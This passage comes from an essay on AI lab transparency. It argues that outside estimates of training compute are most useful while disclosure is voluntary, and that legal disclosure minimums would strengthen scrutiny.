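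Defenders of outside checks can reply that the checks are most useful where disclosure is voluntary or selective. If every lab had to report its training compute publicly, outside estimates would mainly serve to audit those reports. As long as companies choose which figures to release, outsiders need evidence that the companies didn't select. Analysts can make openness less of a disadvantage by giving missing figures as much attention as published ones, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does. Legal minimums for disclosure would help more, because a lab could no longer avoid scrutiny by publishing nothing.
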